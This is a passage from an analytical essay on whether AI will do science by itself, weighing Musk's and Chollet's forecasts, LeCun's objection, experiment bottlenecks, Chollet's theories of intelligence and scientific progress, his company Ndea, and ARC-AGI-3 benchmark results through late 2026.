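Physicists put theories onto grids largely so that computers can simulate them. If the method in Craig's paper works, AI will have helped make particle physics more computational, as Chollet predicted, but by doing some of the thinking that he left to physicists.

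### Tool or discoverer?

On 23 September 2026, the day after Chollet's reshare, Anthropic announced that it had set up a molecular biology laboratory in which Claude agents read the literature and form hypotheses, and human scientists test them. It reported the laboratory's first discovery, a repeating pattern around a known enzyme, which about 950 agents found by searching libraries of DNA sequences for 21 hours. Anthropic compared the pattern to the one that led to CRISPR, the gene-editing technique.

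MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (roughly, "AI companies that cast AI as the discoverer are out of step with how science works") describes the reaction to Anthropic's discovery of a cluster of strange genes and repeats. In a post endorsed by the head of the drug company Eli Lilly, a biologist wrote that finding such a cluster is often easier than working out what the enzyme does and then getting it to do something useful. Anthropic had completed only the first of these steps when the article appeared.

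James O'Donnell reports in MIT Technology Review that critics also pointed to earlier research and suspected Anthropic of exaggerating. He accepts that narrowing down the candidates is valuable, but wants a clearer standard for what counts as a discovery.

Nobody credits a microscope with discovering bacteria, because a person decides where to point it and recognises what is there. If people at Anthropic told the agents what sort of pattern to look for, the agents' role was closer to the microscope's, though they did far more of the looking. If the agents chose the pattern themselves and judged it interesting, "discoverer" seems a fair word, even if somebody else had found the same pattern earlier, provided the agents hadn't got it from their reading.

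The 3SUM algorithm is a much clearer case of AI making the discovery itself, because the person had asked for something else. Alpöge's proof falls between the two, and his account suggests that he and Claude each supplied something essential.

This dispute matters for Musk's forecast, which can come true only if AI itself makes the discoveries, but it makes almost no difference to Chollet's. Nobody could compare millions of DNA sequences by eye in 21 hours, or even in a lifetime, so the search depended on computing regardless of who deserves the credit.

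### LeCun's objection

When Musk said in November that superintelligence had arrived, Yann LeCun replied that this was "a rather strange kind of superintelligence". He wrote that most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours, while no car can yet drive itself everywhere and in all conditions despite billions of hours of training data (NDTV, 2026). He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without being taught.

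One user answered that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training. That is a fair objection to the figure of 20 hours, but 17 years at 16 waking hours a day is only about 100,000 hours, and a billion hours of driving data is 10,000 times as much. Another objected that self-driving cars already carry paying passengers and drive better than people. They can do so without being able to drive *everywhere*, so this doesn't contradict LeCun, though it makes his standard look rather strict. A third said that LeCun sounded like people who had mocked ChatGPT in 2024 for miscounting the letters in "strawberry". Models soon stopped making that mistake, and they may learn to handle LeCun's examples too.

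His objection is weak against the claim that AI will beat people at digital research, since work such as proving the Riemann hypothesis doesn't require skills like driving a car. The objection is much stronger if "all fields" includes laboratory and field work, because handling a frightened mouse or scraping soil from a fragile bone is much more like what the eight-year-old does than like number theory.

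### Waiting for the experiment

Cells would take time to grow even if robots were perfect. Inc. Russia notes that AI can't shorten experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, and that faster theorising leaves scientists with more results to check.

How much this slows research depends on how the time divides. If a project takes $t$ weeks of thinking and computing and $k$ experiments of $w$ weeks each, one after another, it takes

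$$T = t + kw.$$

A project with 40 weeks of thinking and ten six-week experiments would take 100 weeks. An AI that thought instantly would cut this to 60 weeks, a speed-up of only 1.7 times. If the AI also chose its experiments better and needed only five, the project would take 30 weeks. Jaffe and Sherburn measured this ability to choose experiments, although nobody knows whether their results would carry over from experiments on graphics processors to experiments on cell cultures.

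Slow experiments are therefore a strong argument against expecting AI to make biology a hundred times faster, but a weaker one against Musk's claim that AI would be better than people, since he didn't say it would be quick. An AI could plan better experiments than any biologist and still have to wait six weeks for each result, as biologists do.

Musk's date is hard to test because survival results take years to collect. Suppose researchers start a trial in December 2026 to compare cancer treatments chosen by an AI model with those chosen by a panel of doctors, measuring how many patients are alive after five years. Recruiting patients takes time, so the last of them would reach five years in 2032 or later. AI could be better than every doctor at choosing treatments by the end of 2028, as Musk expects, but the trial would not show it until several years later.

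## Does Chollet expect AI to do science by itself?

Yes, though he didn't say so in the 2021 thread. Chollet co-founded a company to build AI that makes discoveries on its own, and by one account he expects general AI by 2030. But his theory of intelligence gives him little reason to be impressed by superhuman results, and he has argued since 2012 that even a very capable AI would not cause explosive scientific progress.

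### Skill and intelligence

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. He argues that a developer can "buy" as much skill as she likes at any one task, by building in knowledge or supplying endless training data. A high score therefore reveals little about how the system would cope with something new. Without its weights and technical details, his formula is roughly

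$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over many tasks of}\ \frac{\text{skill} \times \text{difficulty of generalising}}{\text{built-in knowledge} + \text{experience}}.$$

Suppose a person and a program both start with almost no knowledge of chess, and the person reaches a certain standard after 1,000 games while the program takes 10 million. They now have the same skill, but on this task the program has about one ten-thousandth of the person's intelligence.

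People usually infer intelligence from skill. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must be good at learning. Chollet points out that this inference fails for a machine that got its skill some other way. He concludes that skill at a task never demonstrates intelligence unless the task is to learn a broad range of new skills. On that reasoning, even a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is not evidence of intelligence until we know what went into producing it.

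He still held this view in March 2026, if Summify's machine-generated summary of an interview from that month is accurate (it misspells his company's name). According to the summary, he attributed coding agents' success to training on tasks with checkable answers, such as passing a set of tests, and not necessarily to higher intelligence.

Chollet's definition of intelligence can look like moving the goalposts, but he answers that a chess program displays the intelligence of the people who wrote it. The definition gives no reason to think that machines can't do research. He also writes that skill is a good measure when the task is the goal. A mathematician who wants a theorem proved needn't care how efficiently the prover learned. Efficiency matters more when data is scarce, because a system that needs millions of examples can't help with a disease that has forty known patients.

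### Why he thinks science won't explode

Chollet (2012), in *The Singularity is not coming*, argued that science advances at a steady rate although the resources put into it grow exponentially. By his figures, the number of scientists grew about tenfold every 50 years in the twentieth century, yet physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than in the 50 years before. His explanation was that each major discovery takes some multiple $f$ of the effort that the last one took. If total effort doubles every $d$ years, the time between discoveries is

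$$d \log_2 f.$$

Tenfold growth in 50 years means doubling every 15 years. If $f$ is 2, scientists will make one major discovery every 15 years, however many scientists there are. If their numbers stop growing, each discovery will take twice as long as the one before.

Chollet tried to support this with a small simulation of a field with 100 possible discoveries. Each discovery had a random impact and required a random amount of effort, both between 0 and 100. Researchers arrived one after another with 100 points of effort each and took the best combination of discoveries still available. On average, the first achieved 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. He called this an exponential decline, which exponentially growing resources would cancel out.

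His numbers don't fit an exponential decline, which would go from 801 and 310 to 120, not 246. If researchers take the discoveries with the best ratio of impact to effort first, the total impact after $n$ researchers is about $816\sqrt{n}$ for roughly the first sixteen. That gives individual contributions of 816, 338 and 259, close to what he found. Four times as many researchers would then achieve twice as much, so exponentially growing resources would produce exponential progress at half the rate, until the field began to run out of discoveries. Chollet did say that his model needed checking against data, and told readers to treat it as something from "a random blog". His verbal argument, that each discovery takes a multiple of the effort of the last, does lead to steady progress, but only evidence can show whether science works that way.

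He applied the same reasoning to an AI that improves itself. Each improvement would make the next one faster to find, but the remaining improvements would help less and less, so progress would slow towards zero unless the AI got exponentially more computing power. He allowed that progress might be exponential at first.

His 2017 essay on the intelligence explosion added that a system never improves in isolation, so speeding up one part makes another part the bottleneck. In *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Crivello quotes the essay's conclusion that self-improving systems tend to show "linear or sigmoidal improvement" (sigmoidal growth speeds up, then levels off). Chollet expected civilisation to keep improving at a roughly linear pace in the age of AI. Crivello replied that civilisation's improvement had already become exponential.

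Chollet also argued in 2017 that all intelligence is specialised, so a human brain would be useless in an octopus. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades about self-improving AI, answered him in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He wrote that people solve a far broader class of problems than octopuses do, which is why people have walked on the Moon. He also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, which in three days of playing against itself far surpassed everything people had learned about Go, and asked why the rest of human knowledge should be different. Yudkowsky's reply works better against Chollet's claim about specialisation than against his claim about bottlenecks, partly because self-play can't produce clinical trials.

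In a later interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Chollet said the number of papers measures what science consumes, according to a transcript, AI Podcast's *François Chollet*. He preferred to measure progress by placing discoveries on a timeline and considering how significant each one was. If science were accelerating exponentially, important discoveries would become more frequent towards the present, and he said they don't in physics, biology or medicine. He blamed the growing amount a newcomer has to learn, the difficulty of communicating among so many researchers, and the rising cost of experiments. He admitted that this was no "mathematical proof of anything".

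Chollet also wrote in May 2024 that using language models to generate 100 times more low-quality papers would slow science down (quoted in Willison, 2024).

### Two Millennium Prize problems in eleven weeks

There is decent evidence that research gets harder. The Korea Times' *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence* (2026) cites a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Whether regular doublings are linear or exponential progress depends on whether one counts doublings or transistors. Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of a philosophical paper against the intelligence explosion cites related work by Thompson and colleagues, in which exponentially better hardware brought only linear gains.

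The best evidence on the other side comes from mathematics in late 2026. The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000, and mathematicians solved one of them in the next 26 years. Chivers (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* that OpenAI announced a solution to a second on 8 September 2026, a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. The sort of timeline Chollet described would show many major results close together at its most recent end.

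He could reply that this took a huge increase in resources. RTTNews' *OpenAI Says Internal AI System Solved Longstanding Navier-Stokes Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked at once, exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced roughly 130 billion tokens. That is about 8,000 times as many tokens as the 3SUM session generated.

The reply is fair, but it weakens his conclusion. If AI suddenly multiplied research effort by 1,000 in the example above, where a major discovery comes every 15 years, the next six discoveries would arrive within about a year and a half instead of 90 years. The pace would then fall again unless effort kept growing. Chollet could be right about the long run, even though people who lived through the burst would call it an explosion.

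One autumn in one subject can't show whether this is a burst or a lasting change. Other sciences also have bottlenecks that mathematics lacks. The Korea Times notes that the physicists' laboratory at Los Alamos accounted for only 4% of the Manhattan Project's cost, while 80% went to the plants that made uranium and plutonium.

### Ndea

Chollet announced the company Ndea on 15 January 2025. He gave it "a small but real chance" of creating AI that learns at least as efficiently as people and keeps improving "with no bottlenecks in sight", according to The Decoder's *Ndea's deep learning-guided program synthesis aims to create AI that learns*. The company says in *Ndea*, its profile on the site of the start-up investor Y Combinator, that faster scientific progress now "hinges on one factor", AI capable of independent invention and discovery, and describes a "factory for rapid scientific advancement".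 The profile lists a team of 15.

This is hard to reconcile with the 2017 essay, in which Chollet argued that removing one bottleneck always exposes the next. He may have changed his mind, or he may have been writing as a founder who needed staff and investors. He could also say that AI researchers are one more exponentially growing resource that science needs just to keep up its pace. But "unprecedented scientific progress in our lifetime", another phrase from the statement, means more than keeping pace.

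Ndea's method is program synthesis, an automatic search for a program that does a given job. The difficulty is the number of candidates. With 50 building blocks and programs ten steps long, there are $50^{10}$, or nearly 100 quadrillion. If a neural network can narrow the choice to three plausible blocks at each step, only $3^{10}$, or 59,049, remain. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* describes the system he outlined in a 2025 talk:

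1. A neural network extracts reusable building blocks from large datasets and stores them in a library.
2. Given a new problem, the network suggests which blocks are likely to help.
3. A search program assembles them into a complete program and looks for one that solves the problem.
4. The system adds any useful new block to the library, so later problems become easier.

Chollet compared skill to driving on existing roads and intelligence to building new ones. He said deep learning is good at recognizing patterns quickly but weak at exact rules, which the search is meant to supply.

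### ARC-AGI-3

In the talk *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) said that training ever larger models on ever more data had "plateaued on true generalization". His puzzles are meant to measure that missing ability. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, released their third version, ARC-AGI-3, in March 2026. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to win.

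The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. Ten people play each game for the first time, and the second-best of them sets the standard. If that person needs $h$ actions to complete a level and the AI needs $a$, the AI scores

$$\min\left(1, \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right).$$

An AI that takes ten times as many actions as the person scores 1%. People solved all 135 games, but every leading model scored below 1% at release.

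The next table gives some later results. In the standard set-up, a model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The last column gives scores for set-ups that preserve the model's reasoning between moves and condense the history when it gets long. The last three rows give scores from early December, though GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% by 18 November, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026; roughly, "GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but users point out flaws").

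| 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| By December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| By December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| By December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

The two columns caused an argument in July. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official set-up. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels with its reasoning preserved. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports Chollet's reply that software made for the benchmark was not allowed but general settings open to every customer were, so the higher scores count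 under his rule.

He had also said in the spring that a rapid rise in scores would represent real progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. The best score then rose from under 1% to 99.9% in a little over five months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

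The foundation does not treat this as the arrival of AGI. It calls the games a limited test in closed environments, according to ASCII's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える* (roughly, "OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra surpasses people at taking on the unknown"). *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) had similarly objected to the whole approach because such a benchmark may measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle. The score also counts only actions within a game, not what the model learned beforehand, which belongs in the denominator of Chollet's own formula. Some of the skill could therefore, in principle, have come from a laboratory training the model on similar games.

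GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and invented a shorthand for planning its moves. This is a lot like what Chollet wanted from program synthesis. He may have been right about what AI was missing, but OpenAI built it before Ndea did.

The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that it will test the "invention gap", meaning tasks that need new ideas instead of known ones. Such tasks are much closer to research than a puzzle game is.

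### General AI by 2030

Chollet doesn't seem to have answered Musk's reply in public or commented on the Riemann proof. The closest thing to a response is a December 2026 statement from the ARC Prize team, summarised by Faisal, which cites the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs as examples of AI working exhaustively through open problems once someone has formalised them. That description is less enthusiastic than those most mathematicians gave. It fits the 3SUM algorithm less well, because nobody had asked the model to look for one.

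According to Summify's account of the March interview, Chollet predicts AGI by 2030, around the time of the sixth or seventh version of his benchmark. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. Musk's latest date for AI to "beat all fields" is only two years earlier. The milestones differ, though, because a system that can learn chemistry as efficiently as a good student would still have to learn it before it could beat the field.

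The dependence claim in the 2021 thread is consistent with both this forecast and Musk's, but the skill claim is consistent with neither. The period the thread predicts begins in 2031, a year after Chollet now expects a machine that could learn programming or archaeology as efficiently as any of the scientists he was advising. When he reshared the thread in September, he said the prediction looked obvious and did not mention this conflict.

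His other views soften it somewhat. In July 2026 he still expected demand for programmers to rise, so he presumably doesn't think AGI will suddenly eliminate a profession. If he is also right about bottlenecks, scientists in the 2030s will have AI that can learn any part of their job, but they will still have to wait for the same slow experiments.
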